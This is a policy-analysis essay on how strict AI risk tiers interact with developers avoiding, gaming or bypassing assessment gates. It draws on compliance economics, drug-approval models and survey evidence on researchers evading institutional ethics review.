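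This is some evidence that Opus 4 was in too strict a tier, but the main comparison is weak because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A rough calculation shows how the definition of "dangerous" can affect the decision. Suppose an assessor had started with a 10% probability that the model was dangerous, and expected a trial of a harmless model to find no significant effect 95% of the time. If "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds, finding no significant effect should lower the probability only to about 7%, still above the 6% threshold in the invented example. If it means tripling them, the probability falls to about 3%, below the threshold. The full data contain more information, some suggesting danger and some suggesting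 safety, but the definition would still matter. Anthropic's threshold refers to "significantly" assisting people, without a numerical definition.

The trial also tested less than the threshold covers. It left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory, using a weapon once made, and all chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. They could switch among the models, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of Opus 4. They were also ordinary volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with four hours of training in how to use AI, whereas the danger may come from a few people who are far more determined or skilled. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer tools already make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

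Even if later evidence proved that Opus 4 was harmless, the decision could still have been right. Whether a system is over-classified depends on its true risk, but people have to decide based on what they know at the time. In the invented example, the strict tier over-classifies 90 of 100 projects and is still the better choice.

### The same projects under either rule

That conclusion assumes that the same 100 projects come to the gate under either rule. Sunstein warns that piling up margins of safety may lead people to switch to more dangerous products. The extra 3 units of burden similarly give an AI developer a reason to avoid the gate. A dangerous project causes 20 units of harm in the strict tier and 70 in the light tier, but the full 100 if its developer releases it without going through the gate.

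## How avoidance changes the calculation

A developer who can go either through a risk gate or around it has two sets of costs to compare. Going through means paying the burden of the expected tier, less whatever approval is worth, for instance in sales to customers who insist on it. Going around means risking a penalty and perhaps losing customers or a good name. The developer will submit the project if

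burden − value of approval < expected penalty + other costs of bypassing

where the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Economists have modelled law-breaking in this way since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the simplest version: a firm obeys a rule only if obeying costs no more than the probability of an inspection times the fine.

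Suppose, again with invented numbers, that approval is worth 1 unit to the staffing agency. The fine for bypassing the gate is 10 units, the chance of detection is 10%, and the other costs of bypassing are half a unit, so bypassing costs 1.5 units on average. In the light tier, the value of approval offsets the burden of 1 unit, so the agency submits its tool. In the strict tier, the burden is 4 units, or 3 after subtracting the value of approval. Bypassing costs less than that, so the agency bypasses the gate. The chance of detection would have to exceed 25% for submitting to be the better choice.

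If fines were the only reason to comply, compliance with many rules would probably be low. The US Environmental Protection Agency's median administrative fine in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000, according to Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, yet average compliance in the American pulp and paper industry was about 75% in the early 1980s. Cohen reviews several explanations: regulators watch past offenders more closely, some firms overestimate the chance of an inspection, and some managers care about the company's image or think they should obey the law. Firms may therefore have strong reasons besides fines not to bypass rules. But official compliance rates may also be too high. A 1979 government audit found that only 200 of the 921 air pollution sources listed as compliant actually were.

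The developer can also drop the project. This is the best result a gate could have when the project is dangerous, because it removes both the harm and the burden, but if the project is harmless, the public loses whatever good it would have done. The public loses protection only when a project goes ahead outside the gate, so in the calculations that follow, "leaving" means going ahead without the gate's safeguards. Higher fines deter developers who would leave unlawfully, but not those who use a gap in the rule's scope.

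### The retained-share test

The *retained share* is the fraction of projects that still go through the gate under a given rule. If the leavers are a random mix of the doubtful projects, then

remaining harm = unchecked harm × (1 − retained share × mitigation share)

and the stricter default increases harm whenever

strict retained share × strict mitigation share < light retained share × light mitigation share.

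The 100 doubtful projects would cause 1,000 units of harm if nothing checked them. The light tier prevents 30% of that harm, so the right-hand side is 0.3 if nobody avoids that tier. The strict tier prevents 80% of the harm from projects that stay, so it must keep 37.5% of all the projects to do as well (0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3). If more than 62.5% leave, the stricter default results in more harm than the light tier would have.

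The strict tier loses its advantage sooner when harm and burden are added together. If every project stays, the total is 600 units under the strict tier and 800 under the light tier. If projects leave at random, each one that leaves has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so its departure adds 8 units of harm on average and removes 4 units of burden. Each departure therefore raises the total by an average of 4 units, and the strict tier's 200-unit advantage is gone once half of the projects have left. Including what developers spend on avoidance would make the advantage disappear even earlier.

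The probability threshold also rises as developers leave. It is 6% when everyone stays in the gate, about 6.5% when a fifth leave, 10% when half leave and 30% when three-fifths leave. If more than 62.5% leave, no probability is high enough to justify caution. Departures therefore have little effect on the case for caution at first, but once many developers have left, slightly more departures can eliminate it.

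At that point, more severe harm does not justify the stricter default. When nobody could leave, a worse possible outcome lowered the threshold for choosing the strict tier, but in the retained-share test the size of the harm appears on both sides and cancels out. If each dangerous project did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the turning point for total cost would rise from 50% to about 62%, but it could not exceed 62.5% however severe the harm.

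The gap between the two tiers' safeguards matters much more. If the strict tier prevented 40% of harm instead of 80%, losing a quarter of the projects would cancel its advantage over the light tier. The test also depends on how many developers avoid the light tier. If a fifth do, the strict tier can lose 70% of projects before it does worse than the light one. Some of that fifth may not know the gate exists. Cohen describes a study of American rules on reporting toxic emissions in which ignorance explained much of the non-compliance, though some firms deliberately evaded the rules. Developers who have never heard of a gate will miss it whichever tier is the default, so only the developers who leave because of the stricter rule count against it.

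### Which projects leave

The random mix is a convenient assumption and probably a wrong one. The same 100 projects give very different answers when the leavers are mostly dangerous or mostly harmless:

| Who leaves the strict tier | Departures that cancel the reduction in harm | Departures that cancel the saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A random mix | 62.5 | 50 |
| Dangerous projects twice as readily as harmless ones | 34 | 19 |
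| Only dangerous projects | 6.25 | 2.6 |
| Only harmless projects | Never | Never |

If only dangerous projects leave, each one adds 80 units of harm, so six departures almost cancel the 500-unit reduction and seven more than cancel it. A regulator counting submissions would see them fall from 100 to 93, which might look like normal yearly variation. If all 90 harmless projects leave and the dangerous ones stay, harm remains at 200 units and the burden falls to 40. The total of 240 is lower than the 330 under a perfect test because the harmless projects avoid even the light tier's burden.

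The effect on harm therefore depends on the share of *dangerous* projects that stay. There are good reasons to expect these to leave first. A developer usually knows more about a system than the assessor does, and one who knows of a serious fault can expect long questions and expensive changes. A firm that is careless about safety may also be careless about the law. Heyes also points to "judgement proof" firms, which large penalties don't deter because their assets are too small to pay for the damage they could do. Some corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets for this reason.

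There are equally good reasons to expect the harmless projects to leave first. Their developers gain nothing from safeguards and may feel that the rule was never meant for them. They also risk less by bypassing the gate, because a tool that hurts no one is less likely to be investigated. Suppose applicants' complaints raise the chance of detection to 40% for a dangerous tool, while it stays at 10% for a harmless one. With the fine and other figures from the staffing agency's example, bypassing now costs the dangerous tool's developer 4.5 units, which is more than the net burden of 3, so that developer stays while the harmless tool's developer leaves. But if fixing the dangerous tool raises its burden from 4 units to 8, its developer leaves too. We can't tell from theory which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

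*The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* argues that this kind of self-selection can be useful. A uniform standard wastes money on firms that find compliance very expensive, and a well-chosen penalty would let those firms drop out while the rest complied. This works only if the authority setting the penalty considers both costs and benefits. According to the same paper, enforcement agencies probably won't, because they are likely to give the benefits of compliance more weight than its costs.

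### When firms choose what to submit

The closest formal analysis of which companies seek approval is about medicines. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting model a company that has a rough private idea of whether its product is good and a regulator that does not. The company can run up to two experiments, whose results are public, and then submit the product or withdraw it. The regulator has a higher quality standard than the company and approves a submitted product if its expected quality meets that standard.

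The regulator always refuses a product with no successful experiments and always approves one with two. A mixed record is harder to judge because it may belong to a good product with bad luck or a mediocre one with good luck. When mediocre products are common enough, the regulator does best to refuse some of these submissions, just often enough that companies with mediocre products are unsure whether trying is worthwhile. As a result, the regulator approves some bad products and refuses some good ones.

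When a regulator raises the quality standard, it approves fewer bad products but mistakenly refuses more good ones. Raising the cost of *submitting* has the opposite effect, because the regulator takes a company's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and approves more readily, including more bad products. How good the evidence must be and how much paperwork a tier requires are therefore separate choices, although people who complain about "strictness" usually treat them as one.

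Carpenter and Ting tested part of this on 1,071 drugs approved in the United States. They counted an approval as probably mistaken if at least one highly developed country later withdrew the drug (6.1% of cases) or if the drug failed to enter five or more such countries (2.9%). A 1992 law funded more reviewers and cut approval times, which they treat as a fall in the cost of submission. Faster approval was associated with fewer mistakes in all four of their main estimates, two of which were statistically significant. They warn that other changes in the same years, such as better methods for finding hazards, could explain the result.

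The most useful part of the model for an AI gate is how it sorts products. Companies with poor prospects tend to withdraw, so the products that reach the regulator are better than average. Selection on this scale is normal for medicines. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable records of clinical development, companies had submitted only 2,789. In the model, nobody takes a withdrawn drug, but a developer who withdraws an AI system from a gate can often use it anyway. Where that is easy, the sorting that improves the pool of submissions also leaves the worst projects in use outside the gate, as in the table's third row.

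### Strict standards and weak enforcement

Economists encountered the central problem in pollution control, where inspectors are few and some firms break the rules. In the classic paper, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) argued that an agency without the resources to make everyone comply should usually set a less stringent standard than it would if it could enforce full compliance.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a rule requires ten factories to halve their emissions. Complying costs the first factory 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 10, while a factory that breaks the rule faces an expected fine of 6. Six factories comply, and the group cuts its emissions by 30%. The regulator then demands a 90% cut, which costs each factory twice as much. Now only three comply, and the total cut falls to 27%. Those three make larger cuts than before,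 but not enough to make up for the three that stopped complying. This is the retained-share test again, comparing 0.6 × 0.5 with 0.3 × 0.9.

The result depends on every violator facing the same fine, which gives a factory that has decided to break the rule no reason to clean up. *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones 1989) shows that the recommendation depends on how the penalty is set. If the expected penalty grows with the size of the violation, even violators have a reason to clean up somewhat, and a stricter standard can make them clean up more. Jones concluded from the inspection and penalty policies under then-recent American environmental laws that agencies short of resources should make their standards stricter.

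An AI gate might impose a fixed fine for skipping an assessment, which resembles Viscusi and Zeckhauser's case, or a fine that rises with each missing safeguard, which resembles the case that interested Jones. The kind of penalty makes a large difference in the running example. If projects that leave keep enough safeguards to prevent 20% of their harm, rather than keeping none, more than 83% of projects would have to leave before the stricter default did more harm than the light tier.

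Even a penalty that grows with the violation can backfire if firms can contest it. Heyes describes a model by Kambhu in which a firm can spend money either on cleaning up or on lawyers who reduce the fine. A stricter standard raises the possible fine, so the firm spends more on lawyers. This lowers the penalty for each unit of pollution and leads a non-compliant firm to clean up less. The result assumes that the fine rises linearly with the violation, and it applies only to firms already breaking the rule. In a related model by Nowell and Shogren, where firms can contest enforcement, making legal disposal cheaper always reduces illegal dumping, but raising the fine may not.

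Cohen gives a practical example of these mathematical possibilities. Hilary Sigman estimated that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring its reuse or recycling would significantly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than legal disposal.

Raising the expected penalty can make leaving unprofitable, within limits. Heyes notes that statutes often cap fines and that people see severe but rare punishments as unfair. Firms may also spend money to make inspection harder, for example by buying the land around a plant to keep sensors further away, and more frequent inspections can then make pollution worse. An AI developer can get much the same protection for free by keeping no records of a project. Testing by the authorities may also replace testing by others. In a model by Plambeck and Taylor (2015), a regulator's product tests lead rival firms to run fewer of their own,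 which can reduce efforts to comply. Enforcement also costs money. *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* (Immordino and Pagano, 2003) concludes that the best legal standard gets stricter as a country's income per person rises, partly because stricter laws need more expensive enforcement.

### When the regulator holds back

Strict rules can reduce protection even if every firm obeys them, because the regulator may respond by writing fewer rules. John Mendeloff made this argument about toxic substances, most fully in his book on the US workplace safety agency, *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation: How Overregulation Causes Underregulation at OSHA* (1988). *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), an earlier essay, sets out the reasoning.

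OSHA usually sought the strictest standard that would survive in court. Each standard needed a lot of evidence, and industry sued over nearly all of them, so the agency produced few. By 1981 it had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding, while the government's own research institute had recommended more than 30 other limits that OSHA had not acted on. Mendeloff suggested that five new standards a year, each cutting exposure by 50%, would probably be more cost-effective than one that cut it by 95%. If the hazards were equally large, the five standards would prevent about 2.6 times as much exposure.

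Mendeloff admits that the empirical case for this argument is much weaker than the conceptual one. He lists other reasons for the slow pace of rulemaking, including a shortage of good staff and the usual problems of a new agency, and nobody had done the analysis needed to separate their effects. OSHA was strict and wrote few rules, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

An AI regulator could do the same by keeping the list of high-risk uses short because the duties are heavy. The European Union's 2026 amendment partly fits this pattern, but it postponed the high-risk duties because standards were late, which would have been a problem under lighter duties too. Developers of systems that the law leaves out are not avoiding anything, whatever the reason for the omission, so a count of avoidance would miss the loss.

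### Changing the system instead of leaving

A developer can also stay and alter the system so that it receives a lighter tier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. The Contestant sees the rule and can change the case, at a cost, before the Jury judges it. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so the Contestant makes a change only if it wins acceptance and costs less than 2 units. The Jury wants its decisions to match what each case was like before the change.

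Their example is a school that admits children from homes with many books because such pupils do well. Parents respond by filling the attic with unread books. If the school wants families with at least 50 books, and parents will buy up to 20 more to win a place, it should set the cut-off at 70. Only families that started with at least 50 can reach that number, so the school admits the children it wanted.

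Avoidance is an argument for making an AI gate stricter. Developers may make cosmetic changes to get into the light tier, which Gasiola and colleagues called risk hacking. An assessor who expects this should demand more than would otherwise be necessary. Hardt and colleagues found that their method, which anticipates gaming, beat a standard classifier on spam data from a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming.

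Families with between 50 and 69 books lose out, because they qualify but still have to buy books they don't need. In the model they have no alternative, because the school judges everyone. If they could go to another school, some would, and the higher cut-off would drive away pupils the school wanted. The model also assumes that changes are purely cosmetic. An agency that removes the ranking function from its hiring tool may really have made the tool safer, in which case the gate has worked as intended.

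Calculating the best rule is also hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do for books. But they prove that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can in general find even a rule that is better than its close neighbours. A regulator with a long list of product features and little idea of what each would cost to change should not expect to find a rule that cannot be gamed.

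### Whether developers test

Developers also choose how much to learn about their own systems, and the default affects that choice. Suppose doubtful systems go into the light tier unless there is evidence of danger. The staffing agency could test whether its tool wrongly flags qualified applicants. A clean result would leave the tool in the light tier, while a bad one would add 3 units of burden. The agency therefore has a reason not to test, since testing costs money and could move the tool to a stricter tier but not a lighter one.

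The 1976 US chemicals law that Sachs criticised had this defect, since it put the burden of proof on the government. The law did let the Environmental Protection Agency order manufacturers to run tests. Mendeloff reports that by 1981 an official committee had put 42 items on its priority list for testing. The agency was supposed to respond to each within a year, but it had dealt with only three.

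A stricter default reverses the incentive. If missing evidence alone puts a system in the strict tier, a clean test result is worth 3 units to the developer. The main reply to the argument from avoidance is that a developer who dislikes the strict tier can also get out of it by producing the evidence the regulator lacks. The stricter default may end up over-classifying few systems, because developers of harmless systems will prove that they are harmless.

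A *penalty default* is a rule that at least one party dislikes, chosen to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term in a 1989 article about gaps in contracts. Under an old rule of English contract law, for example, a carrier who delivers a mill's machine part late owes only the losses that a carrier would ordinarily foresee. A miller who stands to lose more has to say so beforehand to be covered, and the carrier can then take more care or charge a higher price. A stricter default for uncertain AI systems similarly makes it the developer's job to disclose what it knows, since the developer can usually learn about the system more easily than anyone else.

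Carpenter and Ting's model gives this formal support. In the model, the regulator refuses every product without a successful experiment, so companies with good and poor prospects alike run the first experiment. This holds only if experiments are cheap enough to be worthwhile for a company with a mediocre product, and if companies can't sell the product without approval.

In the running example, the fairly good test caught 9 of the 10 dangerous projects and cleared 73 projects in all. A developer who knows no more than the assessor therefore has a 73% chance of saving 3 units, so the test is worth up to 2.19 units to them. If the test costs 1 unit, the testing rule lowers the average cost of going through the gate from 4 units to 2.81, and some developers who would have left will now submit.

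But developers and the public prefer different tests. The weaker test caught only 5 of the 10 dangerous projects and cleared 77 projects. It is worth 2.31 units to a developer, which is more than the better test is worth, but relying on it leaves society worse off overall. A rule that rewards clean results therefore encourages developers to choose lenient tests. The reply works only if the assessor decides which tests count.

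How developers respond to a bad result matters even more. The better test flags 27 projects, 9 of them dangerous. If their developers accept the strict tier, total harm falls to 250 units. If they all release their systems outside the gate instead, harm rises to 970 units, even though the test sorted the projects very well. That is well above the 700 units from putting everything in the light tier without any test. Carpenter and Ting rule this out by making every experiment public. Where results are private, a developer can discard a bad one, repeat the test until the system passes, or release the system outside the gate.

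A small firm may drop a harmless project because testing is too expensive, a loss that analyses of error costs can overlook. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* finds that the best burden of proof looks very different once this deterrence of harmless activity is added to the usual trade-off between punishing the guilty and sparing the innocent. *Rules versus Standards* warns that when regulators base requirements on what they learn about a firm's costs, a firm large enough to influence the outcome may deliberately do too little now to get an easier rule later.

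A company's incentive to test also depends on whether the results can change its system's risk category. Under Anthropic's policy, evaluations that showed a model was safe could save the company the cost of the stricter safeguards. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a hiring-software company has much less reason to test for harm, because evidence that a ranking tool treats people fairly cannot move it to the light tier. The company will instead put its effort into describing or redesigning what the tool does.

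## Avoiding assessment: evidence from research ethics review

American universities and hospitals have screened research on people for risk for about fifty years, long enough for researchers to have learned ways to avoid the screening. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. An institution that receives federal money for research on people must now have an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves studies before they begin, or rely on another institution's. The main regulations are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies adopted the same text.

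IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their board) describes three levels of review. A study is exempt if it poses minimal risk and fits a category listed in the regulations, such as anonymous surveys. It then needs only an administrative check. Other minimal-risk studies, such as those that take small blood samples, get expedited review, which the board's chair can handle. The full board meets to discuss anything riskier, along with studies that involve vulnerable people or raise complex ethical questions. Most studies are in the lighter levels. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), puts 67% of applications in the exempt level, 23% in expedited review and 3% in full review.

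The borders between review categories are unclear enough that boards disagree about the same study. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that 68 hospitals received an identical protocol, the document that sets out a study's plan. Most gave it expedited review, some declared it exempt, and 17% sent it to the full board. Approval took from one to 303 days. The boards can't all have been right, so some must have over-classified or under-classified the study.

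### Why boards prefer the stricter level

A board that approves a harmful study, or documents its decision badly, can bring penalties on its whole university. According to IFP, between 1998 and 2002 the federal health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, for failing to follow proper IRB practices. Inspectors at the time focused largely on small procedural lapses. A board that holds up a harmless study for six months faces no comparable penalty, and the researcher bears the consequences of the delay.

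Spellecy and May (2012), in *More Than Cheating*, argue that a board which sees its role as purely protective will err towards refusing, since a study that never takes place cannot hurt its participants. *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), a report by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), similarly objects that the regulations give no weight to what the public loses when a board delays or blocks research. A stricter default can therefore arise from what boards get blamed for, even if no written rule requires it.

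The AAUP's main example is surveys and interviews, which the regulations exempted unless participants were identifiable and disclosing their answers could harm them, for instance by damaging their reputation. The AAUP reports that administrators who feared lawsuits read that exception so broadly that a risk of almost any distress could send a study to the board for review. By 2006, 164 institutions had declined to commit to applying the federal rules to research without federal funding. The AAUP had the impression that many still applied the rules to such research, but it had no count.

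In *Regulating Creativity*, Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007), several of whom had served on or worked for review boards, describe researchers who fear that a breach could cost their university all its federal funding. They also say that board members sometimes spot risks that investigators have overlooked.

This evidence is testimony and history, and it does not measure how often boards choose too strict a level. But most of the 68 hospitals chose the middle level, so the tendency to choose the stricter one is far from universal.

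### What review costs researchers

Ethics review usually delays a study at one institution by weeks. AAHRPP (2022), which accredits research protection programmes, reports that the median times for its academic members in 2021 were 12 days for a decision that a study is exempt, 22 days for expedited approval and 43.5 days for approval by the full board. These times are measured from when the application is complete, so they exclude the time researchers spend preparing it.

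The differences between institutions can be larger than the differences between levels. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, the monthly median between December 2023 and December 2024 ranged from 9 to 25 days for exempt studies, 24 to 51 for expedited ones and 38 to 85 for the full board. Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* gives a median of 62 days for expedited review and 59 for full review. Full review was also faster at the 68 hospitals, with a median of 25 days compared with 30 for expedited review. At such places, a researcher whose study is put in too strict a level may lose no time.

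Studies at several sites have a much harder time with ethics review. The most quoted example is an observational study of treatment for substance abuse. According to the AAUP, its researchers had to spend nearly eighteen months and 17% of their budget obtaining nine approvals. The researchers' own university had approved the study, and the boards at all eight participating medical centres then chose to put it through full review as well. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research*, the original analysis, estimates that these additional reviews cost $56,191, equal to 16.8% of the research grant for the same period. But the 17% includes $29,824 that the boards themselves spent, which the researchers estimated from national data on boards of similar size. The coordinating centre and the local investigators bore the remaining $26,367, or about 8%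 of the grant.

The nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages. Much of the disagreement was about the format of consent forms and questionnaires, and the study's essential procedures never changed substantially. The researchers conclude that the extra reviews had no discernible effect on the protection of participants, though they had done the paperwork themselves and were not neutral. They also point out that no participant suffered an adverse incident, but this proves little because an observational study was unlikely to harm anyone. Still, an eighth full review of the same questionnaire seems unlikely to add much.

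Silberman and Kahn reviewed the published evidence in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards* (2011). They identify multicentre research as the one area where the evidence shows that review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. Elsewhere they accept that the burden is real but find the data too limited to estimate its size.

IFP's more recent fieldwork adds individual cases but no estimates. Its staff informally interviewed researchers and people at independent boards, which review studies for a fee, but IFP does not say how many. The most striking case is a rare-disease study that used only stored samples and waited 2.5 years for approval. The investigators' university steered them to an in-house writer, who took six months to write a first draft. When IFP described the study to an independent board, the board replied that it would almost certainly have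 been exempt, and that a ruling would have cost $1,105 and taken about seven days. A quick ruling on the study's level would have avoided nearly all of the delay. However, IFP is campaigning for wider use of independent boards, and one extreme case does not show how common such delays are.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed its researchers in 2016. It invited 1,257 people with a recently active study, received 590 replies and analysed 562. Almost half of those 562 respondents had "given up or almost given up" on a project out of frustration with the review process. Even if none of the others invited had done so, the figure would still be more than a fifth of everyone invited.

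That result is weaker evidence of avoidance than it looks. Researchers who almost gave up still went through review, and the university did not report them separately from those who did give up. Respondents' main complaints included the application software and high fees as well as over-regulation of minimal-risk studies, so lighter classification would have removed only some of the frustration. They also thought well of the board's staff. The university surveyed only people with a study in the previous two years, so it missed anyone who had given up research on people altogether.

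### Changing the topic or the design

Frustration with ethics review gives researchers a motive to avoid it, and a few sources describe how they do so. The mildest response is to change the topic, or to change the design so that the study needs no review. Zach Warren, then a doctoral student at Georgetown University, surveyed investigators whose studies the Georgetown board had reviewed. According to *Researcher promotes IRB efficiency rating system*, a trade-press article, 6% said they had changed their design or topic to avoid a review. Another 23% reported delays, and 38% described a positive experience.

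The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate, and Warren called the sample small. If he had 50 replies, 6% would be three people. He also had a grievance against the board, which had taken five months to approve his survey about creativity in Afghanistan and had insisted on signed consent forms from people who did not sign papers. The sample left out anyone who had avoided the board completely, so 6% could be too low. The figure could also be too high as a measure of harm, because a researcher who stops recording names to qualify for exemption has made the study safer.

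Bledsoe and colleagues describe the same behaviour at Northwestern University. They call it "deterrence", meaning that people drop or distort research in anticipation of the board's review. They also describe "consensual censorship", in which researchers and board members settle on wording and practices that both know will pass. Their observations come from hundreds of cases they knew about at one university, and they don't report how often either behaviour occurs.

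A later study, *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, compares hospitals in lower- and middle-income countries that joined an international clinical study, PARITY, with others that did not. Of the 21 that stayed out, 52% required a legal review of the protocol, against 24% of the 46 that joined. Boards at the hospitals that stayed out were also less likely to waive consent (47% against 82%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they required a full-board review. Staying out was thus associated with the added paperwork rather than the level of review. The comparison can't show that the paperwork kept hospitals out, since those with more demanding procedures may differ in other ways too.

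### Not submitting the study

The best figures on researchers who skip review come from *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight* (Wynn, 2011). Wynn, an anthropologist, advertised an online survey on mailing lists and blogs and asked departments at 123 universities in five English-speaking countries to pass it on. She received 315 responses, 284 of them complete. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Wynn warns that people with memorable experiences of ethics committees may have been more likely to respond, and that she reached many respondents through her own acquaintances. Two-thirds of respondents had received their highest degree since 2000, and she thinks anthropologists working outside universities were under-represented.

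In this group, 59% always sought approval, 17% usually did, and 13% never did. The 13% is not a rate of evasion, because some researchers had no committee to apply to, and 14 respondents came from universities without any ethics review. When Wynn asked an open question about why people did or did not submit their work, twelve people (4%) said that review was too daunting, tedious, inconvenient or unreasonable. Another eleven said that it would not make their research more ethical. If those groups do not overlap, about 8% gave a reason that amounts to rejecting the process, and only about half of them were reacting to its burden.

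When Wynn asked researchers why they submitted their research for ethics review, 60% of those who answered said that a university, funder or host country required it. Some feared they would otherwise not get published or receive tenure, and one was fairly sure of being fired if caught skipping review. Only 17% said they submitted because review was useful, morally right or standard practice.

In *The IRB Paradox*, the psychologists Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005) collected accounts of more deliberate evasion. They argue that overzealous boards may encourage deceit by investigators who feel unjustly treated. In one account, an investigator who thinks his board's consent rules are too strict never applies for approval, and accepts the risk that someone will notice when he publishes. In another, a researcher routinely begins collecting data before approval arrives.

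These stories do not show how common avoidance is. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), an article based on an interview with Gerald Koocher, describes the survey behind them. The two psychologists posted more than 1,000 questionnaires to federally funded biomedical investigators and to psychologists, and about 400 to 600 came back, a response rate below 60%. Some respondents telephoned with their own accounts, which the two adapted for publication. Patricia Keith-Spiegel, in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), says she began by hearing such anecdotes from various institutions, mostly about social and behavioural researchers because that is her field.

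Keith-Spiegel also ran an experiment to test the idea that unfairness leads to misconduct. Researchers read about an investigator who broke the rules after a board turned him down. How fairly the board treated him varied between versions of the story. Researchers who thought the board had treated him unfairly still disapproved of his conduct but were much more sympathetic to him. Sympathy for a fictional person is weak evidence of what the researchers would do themselves.

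### Relabelling research as something else

Investigators can also avoid review by calling a project something other than research. In Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's example, an investigator who finds her board arrogant gathers data through ordinary classroom assignments and homework. When she finds something interesting, she asks the board for permission to use existing data. Her application is truthful but incomplete, and the students have already taken part by the time she submits it.

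In hospitals, the obvious way to avoid ethics review is to label a project quality improvement, meaning work intended to improve an organisation's own services rather than to produce general knowledge. A questionnaire for doctors about video appointments could be either research or quality improvement, depending on what its designers say it is for. *Reining in IRB Review in the Revised Common Rule* says the most significant omission from the latest version of the rules is that they don't settle when quality assurance needs review.

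Work labelled as quality improvement is often published. *Perceptions and Use of Telehealth* reports a survey of clinicians at eight medical centres of the US veterans' health system, and *Enhancing access to nephrology care* describes the redesign of a software dashboard for kidney specialists. Official committees classified both projects as quality improvement, so neither is an example of evasion. But evasion would be hard to detect, because the published paper would include the same sentence whether the label was honest or chosen to avoid review.

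None of the surveys described above covered the relabelling of research as quality assurance or improvement. UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that 4% of applications at the Colorado Springs campus were for quality assurance or improvement projects. The share was 1% in fiscal 2026. But these figures include only projects whose leaders consulted the board. Relabelling is plausible and easy, but its frequency is unknown.

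### Giving incomplete answers

Some researchers go through the review process but mislead the reviewers. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher describe an investigator who writes long, dull protocols in the hope that reviewers will stop reading, and who leaves out or distorts whatever they might object to. Spellecy and May mention researchers supplying misleading information to gain exempt status. They also refer to surveys in which clinical researchers admitted to omitting information or lying, but they do not give a rate.

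Researchers may give incomplete answers by mistake, and a board that sees only the form cannot easily tell whether they misunderstood or lied. *More Than Cheating* also discusses a project connected with the discredited stem-cell research of the Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk. The University of Pittsburgh declared the project exempt based on information from its investigator, and Spellecy and May treat this as an example of a common misunderstanding about which studies qualify for exemption.

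This behaviour is especially problematic for anyone who counts submissions. The records list the study as reviewed and approved, so the share of studies retained looks intact even though the safeguards were designed for a different study.

### Objections to this evidence

All of these figures are self-reported, and they could be too low or too high. Researchers may hide conduct that could end their careers. Most of those IFP interviewed would criticise their own board only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. But researchers who are angry at their board are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and blaming the board for an abandoned project is more comfortable than admitting to a lack of time or a weak idea.

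Researchers are also poor judges of whether a board's demands were worthwhile. In Wynn's survey, 76% of respondents said their committee had asked for no significant modifications the last time they applied, and 20% said it had asked for major changes. Of that 20%, roughly 50 people, 32% thought the changes would be bad for participants and only 8%, about four people, thought the changes would protect them. Those four may have been right, or some of the others may have missed a danger in a project they cared about. *Researcher's Can't Say "Trust Me"*, an analysis written for computer scientists, notes that Congress acted in 1974 because scientists had spent decades promising that their own ethics were protection enough, and experience had proved otherwise. Many of Wynn's respondents also saw value in the system, with 56% agreeing that review in general protects the rights and welfare of participants.

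Perhaps some of the lost studies should not have gone ahead. If a researcher at Madison gave up on a project because the board kept asking how she would protect abused children from being identified, and she had no answer, the review worked as intended. The university did not report how risky the abandoned projects were, and neither Warren nor Wynn measured the risks of the work that avoided review. This missing information matters most for the retained-share test, because the test gives a very different answer when the dangerous projects are the ones that leave.

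Keith-Spiegel guesses that the more extreme evasion is rarer in biomedical research, where participants face greater risks and discovery is more likely. If so, researchers are most likely to evade review when their studies are harmless, and strict review does little hidden harm. This is an informed guess, but Keith-Spiegel mostly heard about evasion in other fields.

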